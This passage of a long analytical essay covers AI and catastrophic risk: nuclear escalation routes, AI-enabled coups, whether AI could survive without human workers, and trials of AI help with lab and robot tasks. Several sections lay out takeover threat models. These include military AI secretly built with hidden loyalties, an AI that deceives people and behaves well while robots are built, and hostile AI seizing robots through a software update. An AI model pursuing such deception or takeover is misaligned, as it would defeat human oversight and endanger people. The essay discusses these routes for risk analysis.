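The attack did serious damage to Russia's bomber force but much less to its nuclear arsenal. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) gives estimates of 47 to 58 Tu-95MS aircraft and 13 to 15 Tu-160s before the attack. Russia lost seven, or 10 to 12 percent of these strategic bombers. Such aircraft make up only 12 to 13 percent of the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry Russia's nuclear weapons, so the loss comes to between 1 and 2 percent of the total. Russia makes about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing seven would take at least seven years.

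Cheap drones made the attack possible, but it still took many people. Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones and as many operators, and Liang reports that preparations took a year and a half. People chose the targets and flew most of the drones. Ukraine's security service said AI kept some drones on their planned route after they lost contact with their pilots, which may have made the attack more reliable.

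Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and Starchak gives two reasons. Russia's nuclear doctrine is meant mainly to deter the United States and prevent a global war. Russia had also used these bombers for years to fire conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, so in practice they had become part of an ordinary war. He argues that Russian planners had wrongly assumed nobody would attack the bombers for fear of a nuclear response. That assumption helps to explain why the aircraft were standing in the open.

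Ukraine had already attacked Engels, one of Russia's main bomber bases, several times. Russia's repeated restraint is encouraging, but there are too few cases to rule out a substantial risk of nuclear escalation. If each of five attacks had carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear response, the chance of no nuclear response would still have been 77 percent (0.95⁵).

Starchak's reasons also apply poorly to other targets. He warns that similar operations could strike land-based missiles or nuclear-armed submarines in port. Russia doesn't use its intercontinental missiles in Ukraine, and it relies on them much more than on bombers for nuclear retaliation. He also says Russia might rebuild its nuclear forces without outside monitoring. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, and the treaty's term ran only to February 2026.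 The attack provoked no immediate escalation, but it could eventually lead to a larger and less transparent Russian arsenal.

### From military AI to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues think AI is more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. They distinguish several kinds of escalation. A state may escalate intentionally, because it expects to gain from striking first, or inadvertently, because it acts on false information. Escalation is accidental if human and machine failures combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on, and catalytic if a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting.

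The table sets out their six routes. Nuclear command here includes the sensors, communications, computers and people that a state uses to detect an attack and order or prevent a launch.

| Route | How it could lead to nuclear use | Type of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software authorises a launch, or draws up a list of targets that nobody checks | Decision software |
| Pressure on leaders | AI speeds up a war, or leaders believe the enemy's AI is faster than theirs, so they act before they understand a warning | Mostly decision software |
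| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid, an intelligence network or a vehicle that nuclear forces rely on | Mostly control software, possibly uncrewed vehicles |
| False information | AI-generated disinformation misleads leaders or the public during a crisis | Software that produces text, images or video |
| Hacking | AI helps an intruder disrupt nuclear command, or a state mistakes another intrusion for such an attack | Hacking software |
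| Strategic stability | Drones track nuclear forces so well that a first strike looks possible | Drones and the software that guides them |

Drones are central only to the last route. A nuclear state deters attack partly by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, often on submarines. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea, and an enemy must track all of them for a first strike to succeed. If the enemy has an independent 50 percent chance of tracking each one, its chance of tracking all four is about 6 percent. If underwater drones raise the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the chance of tracking all four rises to about 66 percent. The enemy might be tempted to strike, and the state that owns the submarines might launch early for fear of losing them.

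Autonomy is especially important under water. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, note that the ocean blocks signals so well that remote control is difficult or impossible. They describe BlueWhale, an Israeli underwater drone that hunts submarines and can operate for two to four weeks. But BlueWhale doesn't show that anyone can reliably follow a quiet submarine across an ocean. The calculation above also assumes a perfect attack once all four submarines have been found.

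Drones can be dangerous without finding every submarine. Maas and colleagues point out that a drone sent only to watch a missile base could look like a scout for a first strike. The country being watched has to guess the drone's purpose.

A drone attack could also lead to catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes a conflict between two states. Starchak asks how a state would identify the organiser of an attack like Ukraine's if nobody claimed responsibility. Ukraine claimed its June 2025 attack at once, and the war was already under way. Restraint would be much harder after an unclaimed attack on nuclear bombers in peacetime, when two nuclear powers were close to war.

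Most of the other routes do not depend on drones. Garcia (2026), writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, focuses on decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She argues that these systems leave less time for human judgement and may behave unpredictably when events differ from their training data. If both sides use them, each has to act faster to keep up. She considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term danger, partly because it could cause more false alarms.

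Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models tended to recommend escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, without clear reasoning. This is a reason not to put such models in charge of a crisis, but it gives little evidence of how a general who can ignore their advice would act.

Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launches, and senior American defence officials have said that a person will always take part in the decision. Maas and colleagues also report an argument that there are too few reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers to train targeting software well. These points apply mainly to automated decisions, and a commander with the final say may still have only minutes to judge an incorrect software warning.

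Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war matters because so many people could die. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people. Raising the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points would add 285,000 expected deaths, more than 400 times the number of civilians killed by long-range weapons in Ukraine in 2025. Nobody has measured how much AI changes that chance, and the death estimate assumes that the United States would use its entire 1962 arsenal. A smaller nuclear war could still cause famine by filling the upper atmosphere with smoke, but scientists disagree about how severe the effect would be.

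### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could make war more common even if they worked as promised, followed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than soldiers would. When machines replace soldiers, fewer families on the attacking side lose someone, so leaders face less opposition at home.

With fewer soldiers at risk, a powerful state could invade a weaker one with less fear of a public backlash. Two equally strong states might be more willing to risk small clashes because they would lose mostly machines. But a small clash can grow into a larger war, in which people may be fighting too.

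Total deaths depend on the number of wars and the average number of people killed in each. If automation halves the deaths per war but triples the number of wars, total deaths rise by half. With the same halving, total deaths fall if the number of wars less than doubles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite earlier research on how dominance in a new military technology can increase small conflicts and terrorism, but they don't estimate the number of wars or the deaths per war for autonomous weapons.

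They also expect weaker countries that can destroy only their enemy's machines to retaliate in other ways, possibly through terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Iran's response to an air campaign partly fits this prediction, since it struck commercial data centres in Gulf countries that hadn't launched the campaign. But the campaign didn't depend on autonomous weapons. Strong states have long used aircraft and missiles to attack weaker ones at little risk to their own troops, so autonomy may change air wars less than invasions.

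The war in Ukraine gives reason to doubt that drones will reduce the need for soldiers. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues described autonomous weapons as few in number and not yet central to any country's defence. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now rely heavily on drones but still need large numbers of soldiers. The drones seem to have replaced shells and aircraft more than infantry, whose losses remain very high.

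Their argument is therefore strongest for one-sided wars in which machines can do the work of troops on the ground. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the technology already exists for a tracked vehicle to move, detect enemy troops and fire at them. Occupying a town also requires searching homes, guarding prisoners and dealing with residents. Even if robots did those jobs, other restraints on the aggressor would remain, because the victim could still bomb its cities and the war would still cost money.

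Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons. They also call for detailed public reports and independent observers, because crimes would be easier to hide in a war with fewer human witnesses. The obvious objection to their main proposal is that it keeps soldiers in danger partly so that leaders will hesitate. A government would struggle to justify this to a soldier's parents, and it might also fear losing to an enemy that used only machines. Governments would accept independent observers more easily, although armies at war often keep them away.

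### Coups and the power to refuse

Soldiers also restrain their leaders by refusing orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could weaken this restraint. In the past, anyone who seized power needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and officials to run the state. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might need almost no cooperation from others to seize power.

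They identify three sources of danger. A head of state or company might replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into a system during development, so that it appeared to serve the army but obeyed someone else. A small group might have sole access to AI that was unusually good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Drones and robots matter most in the first two cases, where the plotters gain control of machines that can use force.

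Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, each with an independent 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent (0.9²⁰). If one commander controlled the same firepower through software, the chance would be 90 percent. The example exaggerates how well armies protect against coups, because plotters rarely need every unit and officers often wait to see which side is winning, but it is still harder to win over 20 people than one.

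Software could also make a coup harder. If every armed robot ran the same program and that program refused illegal orders, none of them would take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose designing military AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for hidden loyalties, and spreading control of it among several people or bodies. These safeguards would work only if the plotters couldn't alter the software. Someone would also have to specify what counts as an illegal order, which is hard when two people claim to be the lawful president.

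Drone forces still need many people. With the crew sizes from the earlier secret-group example, flying 1,000 FPV drones at once would take about 3,000 people, or 150 if software flew the drones and chose the targets. Those 150 could still refuse, but plotters could recruit 150 loyal followers much more easily than 3,000.

Refusal by support staff also takes effect more slowly than refusal by soldiers. A soldier who won't fire can stop an attack on a parliament within the hour. If technicians walk out, the drones are still charged and working, and a coup may be over before anything breaks. The army's need for technicians is therefore a better safeguard against years of repression by robots than against a sudden seizure of power.

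Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the little-studied ways autonomous weapons might cause harm on a larger scale. Drones can already watch and kill people, but coup plotters would still need guards, police and officials to hold buildings, make arrests and keep the country running. A coup could become easier well before robots can do those jobs, if drones reduce the number of people the plotters need to the few thousand who would have obeyed them anyway.

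## What AI systems still need from people and machines

A robot army would still need technicians, and an AI system acting against humanity would depend on far more people. Some sceptics conclude that an AI could not wipe out humanity without shutting itself down, which is very probably true of the AI systems of 2026. How long it stays true depends largely on progress in robotics. Even now, this dependence on people rules out only some of the harms an AI could do.

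### The dependence argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems run on chips, power stations, cooling equipment and buildings, all of which wear out.
2. People make, run and repair these things, and no machines can yet do all of that work without them.
3. If those people died or stopped work, the equipment would fail and the AI systems would stop.
4. An AI system with long-term aims has to keep running to achieve them.

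Conclusion: an AI system with long-term aims would defeat itself if it destroyed its suppliers before it could replace them.

The second premise is hard to dispute at present. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, points out in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that removing people would still cut output to zero in every major sector of the economy. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, but the machines would sit idle without them.

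The third premise does not specify how soon the AI systems would stop. A power station that burns fuel might run for days without deliveries, while solar panels can work for years with little attention. The fourth premise concerns motives, so counting robots or technicians cannot show whether it is true.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, which rested on people being too numerous, adaptable and spread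 out.

| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible route to extinction | Too few warheads to kill everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Extinction possible, likelihood unknown | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak |
| Deliberate global warming | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Vast chemical production, hidden from international monitors |

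A war or epidemic could kill billions of people and still fall short of the study's standard. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover.

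The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of them would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but he opposes halting AI development to prevent it.

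Two of the four requirements are physical. According to the summary in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an AI would need human help or generally capable robots to handle a disease. It would then need to reach the survivors after most of the people who maintain it had died. RAND's researchers expected that the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

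RAND uses dependence differently from the argument above. In its version, the AI has to survive, whether or not it cares about its own future, because killing the last isolated communities takes further work. This version therefore holds up better if the AI has strange motives, but it applies only if that work is unfinished when the maintainers die.

Deliberately warming the planet may not require an AI to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer says the gases in question stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet would keep heating after the AI's computers had stopped. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for this scenario, and such survival is not one of them. An AI would still have to direct a huge industrial programme without anyone stopping it, which would take the cooperation of many people.

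### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied that RAND had studied the wrong obstacle. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The Observatory argued that once an AI had control, it could bring about human extinction at any pace and by any method.

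The group also objected to using only three scenarios, because the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. An AI might manipulate public opinion until few people wanted to resist, or steal money and pay people to do its physical work. The Observatory also noted that RAND had treated two of its three routes to AI-caused nuclear war as serious risks, and had set them aside mainly because one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

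The objection to RAND's standard is good, because governments have ample reason to prevent any nuclear war, even one that leaves survivors. The Rotterdam example is less convincing. Germany already had soldiers in the Netherlands who could occupy the country after it surrendered, and an AI without human followers or capable robots would have no such force. Bombing has also often failed to make a country surrender, as in Ukraine.

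An AI that ruled through frightened or well-paid people would still depend on them. Its control might last for years, but its subjects could end that control if enough of them stopped work together. The Observatory's reply therefore doesn't refute the dependence argument's premises, but it shows that an AI could do enormous harm even if they are all true. Cotra agrees, and writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it firmly while they still needed people for key physical tasks.

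### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that people could argue about more precisely than "artificial general intelligence" (*Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra, 2026). Her test is whether an AI population could keep growing if everyone suddenly died. The population consists of the AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them.

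Just to stay switched on, AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. The systems might at first make more copies of themselves by shrinking their models and improving their software, which needs no new hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers and build new data centres and power stations. If they kept growing, they would eventually need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

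An AI that knew how to do all this would still need robots in place to do the physical work. It might be able to run a power station, yet shut down when the human operators were gone because nobody had installed the robots it needed. Cotra expects the delay between AI having the skills and the robots being installed to last no more than a couple of years. She argues that AI companies and chip makers already automate what they can and would rush to use systems that could do the rest.

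In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines three stages of automation. For example, a chip factory where people and AI systems together make 1,000 wafers a day reaches adequacy when machines alone could make any wafers, say 20. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, for instance if people alone could make 300 wafers and machines alone 400. It reaches supremacy when output would rise without people, perhaps to 1,050, because they only slow the machines down.

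Adequacy might let an AI population survive, though perhaps at a much smaller size. If machines alone make *q* chips a year and a share *d* of working chips fails each year, the number in use settles at *q*/*d*. With 50,000 new chips a year and a tenth of the stock failing, it would settle at 500,000, even if people had left behind 10 million. The same arithmetic applies to robots, transformers and pumps, and whichever ran short first would limit the size of the population. If an essential part could not be replaced, the population would eventually fall to zero.

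Cotra thinks AI systems are close to adequacy in AI research and expects them to reach it within a couple of years. She expects a few more years of research, much of it done by AI, to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places. People who write about robots find this last part of her forecast the hardest to believe.

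### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* contains two forecasts that are decades apart. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would imply about 7 percent a year or more, and Lee's twenty-year forecast about half of 1 percent or less.

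Both agree that the humanoid robots now on sale are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor software. She argues that self-driving cars had the same problem, and that if better AI could operate today's robot bodies, thousands would already be available. Tests of how well AI models handle physical work are directly relevant to this claim.

Lee also blames robots' bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, so a person can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Dancing is easier for a robot, though it looks harder, because it depends mostly on the physics of the robot's own movement. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument, as she understands it, that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot to match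 it. She added the common reply that a self-driving car has worse vision than a person but compensates with radar and lasers, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

Lee gives a reason to think dexterous hands matter less than he first suggests. If reliable robots with clumsy hands became very cheap, he says, people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. That would work for new factories but help much less with the old pipes, cables and crawl spaces that keep existing factories supplied.

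Lee's objection about repair is harder to answer. He describes a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and its owner has to return it to the factory. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Six years before the debate, Lee had visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well and needed no technical breakthrough, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and low profits held them back. He thinks that once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

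He also doubts that companies will want to remove the last people from a job. A machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of many tasks more cheaply than a humanoid if someone carries the parts to it. It then makes business sense to automate 95 or 99 percent of the work and hire a person for the rest. Output could rise enormously while AI systems still depended on people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together instead of one at a time.

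Another dispute is over tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on this work before then, because automating it is profitable, and that much more capable systems could learn the rest by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

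It is uncertain how profitable it would be to replace chip factory staff with machines. Lee asked whether a factory would run much faster without its staff, since routine tasks there are probably automated already. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and Collier noted that American plans to make more chips at home face a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but still wondered whether machines could supply the missing expertise.

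Cotra's first reply seems the better one. Learning by trial and error takes time, and an AI that had already lost its human suppliers would have to learn while its chips and robots wore out. Learning from the workers beforehand would be much safer, and is also how companies would normally automate a factory.

Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people. Nobody appears to have made a careful count, and she wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. She thinks it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000, because an AI could coerce or win over a thousand people much more easily than tens of millions.

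Lee agrees that AI could run a society through human workers long before robots could replace them. The workers might wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because a mine in Chile needs someone on site, and so does every logging camp, telephone pole and other place where a robot can do only 99 percent of the job.

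AI systems may be able to stop depending on human labor without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very advanced AI directing laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out but suspects the technology would take decades to develop. There is no production trend to measure, so their disagreement is about how quickly AI much cleverer than people could invent new technology.

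### How many robots there are

For the robot route, both forecasters want to watch how many humanoids companies make, how well the robots work and how much they cost to run. Even the number made is uncertain. The table gives four counts for the first half of 2026. The first three are from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the last is from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

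| Who counted | Robots shipped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 | China |

Zhang's figure for China alone is nearly double Counterpoint's for the world, partly because companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which specialises in legged robots, complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Sources agree more on where the robots come from. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the same Chinese share as Zhang.

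Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Smart Analytics counted 5,100 robots in the first half of 2025 (An ninh Thủ đô, *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*). Counterpoint put installations for the whole year at 16,000 (Mreža, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*) and expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*). Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

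Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps a data centre running. El Diario Web reports that 33.6 percent went to entertainment, 27 percent to research and data collection, 12.8 percent to manufacturing and 4.9 percent to logistics. If those shares apply to Counterpoint's 22,000 robots, fewer than 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. Smart Analytics, evidently using broader categories, puts industrial and commercial uses together at over 70 percent, but An ninh Thủ đô reports that the number of robots doing economically useful work is still fairly small.

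The number of working humanoids depends on how fast production grows and how long each robot lasts. Suppose companies make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year. After *n* years they will have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots. If each robot lasts a week, like the one in Lee's example, and nobody repairs it, the number working at any time is about 1/52 of that year's production.

| Year | Made that year | Made so far | Working, if each lasts a week |
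|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 190 |
| 7 | 640,000 | 1.27 million | 12,000 |
| 14 | 82 million | 164 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 | 5.2 billion | 10.5 billion | 101 million |

Total production passes 1 million robots in year 7 and 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, in year 14. The number in working order reaches 100 million in year 15 if each robot lasts a year, or in year 20 if each lasts a week.

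The calculated delay for a robot that lasts only a week is just six years because the calculation assumes that production keeps doubling. By year 20, factories would have to make about two robots a year for every three people alive. Mines, motor factories and power grids would almost certainly fall behind long before that. If production stopped growing at 82 million robots a year, there would never be more than 1.6 million of these robots working at once.

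Repair could replace much of that production, but it also takes labour. If a robot works for 100 hours before it fails and other robots spend 10 hours fixing it, upkeep takes a tenth of the fleet's work. If fixing it takes 100 hours, the robots have no time for anything else. Public figures on breakdowns are scarce. IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* reports that Figure AI's robots ran for a total of 1,250 hours in an 11-month trial at a BMW plant. That averages less than four hours a day, and the article doesn't mention how often the robots needed repair.

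If production instead started at the 50,000 robots Counterpoint forecasts for 2026 and doubled every year, total production would pass 100 million in 2036, when Cotra's ten years end. Smart Analytics expects slower growth, from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030. That is about 70 percent a year, and at that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2039.

Production alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date, which is compatible with Lee's own estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use. They disagree about whether that period has begun. Cotra would extrapolate a steady trend in capable robots, as analysts do for solar panels. Lee thinks no robot can yet reliably and cheaply do what a person can. If so, 2026 is not the first year of the trend. The uses reported so far support Lee's view, although a large improvement in software could change the value of robots already sold.

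### Harms that dependence does not prevent

The dependence argument is convincing against a scenario in which an AI kills everyone within the next few years and then carries on without them. It is much weaker against an AI that kills many people but leaves its suppliers alive. Those suppliers need farmers, doctors and shops, so to keep them working, the AI would have to spare many others too. But the world economy kept running through wars and epidemics that killed tens of millions of people, which is about 1 percent of today's world population or less.

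The argument also doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan for its own future. A trading program won't avoid a ruinous trade just because bankruptcy would get it switched off. Similarly, software that gave a false warning of a nuclear attack could help start a war that destroyed its own data centre. An AI with long-term aims might also misjudge how long it could last without people. RAND's researchers thought extinction could not happen by accident in any of their scenarios, but a smaller catastrophe could.

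When a person uses AI as a tool, the motive comes from the person. An extremist who gets AI help with an attack may not care whether the AI, or anyone else, survives. The attack also leaves intact the power stations and chip factories the AI needs. Most of the drone attacks that armed groups could carry out are of this kind, so the dependence argument barely applies to them.

The hardest case is an AI that understands its dependence on people and bides its time, behaving well while people build the robots that would replace them. Businesses would pay for useful robots, so the AI wouldn't need a secret factory. People would probably see the robots as ordinary progress, and the danger would depend on the AI's goals, which are much harder to observe. Cotra suggests asking how any AI that might attempt a takeover would eventually become self-sufficient, then watching for steps in that direction.

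The wait could be shorter if AI first makes human workers more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: people doing physical work under AI direction, then robot factories that need no human labour, then nanotechnology. A forum version of it estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. AI systems would still depend on people as much as ever during that stage, but those people would be building machines that could end that dependence.

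Until then, people could in principle stop a dangerous AI by cutting off its power or refusing to repair its equipment. But they would have to recognise the danger and act together, and an AI that paid its workers well might give each of them a reason to carry on. Their leverage also shrinks as the AI needs fewer workers, and they could lose it sooner if the AI took control of other people's robots. RAND warns in a separate paper that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve hostile AI.

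One response is to deliberately keep AI systems dependent on people. In a comment on Understanding AI, a reader proposed banning humanoids and other robots that can do physical work only people can do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Such a ban would give up much of the benefit of robots, including their use in dangerous jobs, and it would do little unless China joined, since Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. According to An ninh Thủ đô, the United States restricted imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots in July 2026 for national security and cybersecurity reasons, but American companies can still build their own.

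## How well AI models handle physical work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models, which already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, would also help beginners do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks trying to complete a series of biology tasks. The tasks have legitimate uses but could also help someone trying to cause harm.

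The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using the models. Participants worked alone and had no laboratory training except in safety. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

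Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few people completing the sequence, the trial was too small to measure an effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Other results looked better for AI, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference, which narrowly missed statistical significance, was on a task that 68.8 percent completed with AI and 55.3 percent completed without it. Completion rates were also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

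Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might more than double it, although the estimated probability that it helps is 86 percent. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

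The ratio for one task can't simply be multiplied across several tasks to get the overall gain. Three tasks at 1.4 each would give a factor of 2.7, but the model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.3. In the invented six-step attack described earlier, AI raised the chance of success at the knowledge step fivefold. If AI instead raised it by a factor of 1.4, the overall chance would rise only from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 360.

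Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to move and handle things. The models gave usable instructions for some procedures but often made mistakes when a task needed specialised analysis. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't show what newer ones can do. Newer models may make fewer of those specialised mistakes, but better answers might still be of little help to someone who lacks practice. A real attacker could also have skilled partners and more than eight weeks. There appears to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models.

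### Language models as robot operators

AI has helped people more when the machine already had the physical skill. A commercial robot dog can already walk and balance, so the buyer mostly needs software to direct it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight employees with no robotics expertise were randomly split into two teams and tried to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use the company's Claude model completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

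Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Wrong information online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest connection method, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. With only two teams, one unusually good or confused member could have changed the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so those without it may have struggled more than people who weren't used to having it.

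In a second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the model averaged under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

It could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a hand controller had managed this with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it, so the robot's body was capable of the task. This slightly supports Cotra's view that robots are limited mainly by their software.

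*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested judgement more than precise movement. Language models had to deliver butter using a small wheeled robot. The robot's software mapped rooms and avoided obstacles, while the models chose where to go, interpreted photographs and exchanged messages with people. Each model attempted six tasks, five times each. Three people then operated the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

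| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete a whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

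The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, while people averaged 95 percent. Choosing the best model for each task would have raised the average to only 50 percent. Gemini beat Claude Opus 4.1 by one success in 30 attempts, so the ranking of the leading models means little. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 percent on route planning to luck, because after repeated failures the robot drifted around a corner and ended up close enough to its destination. A version of Gemini trained for robots scored only 27 percent.

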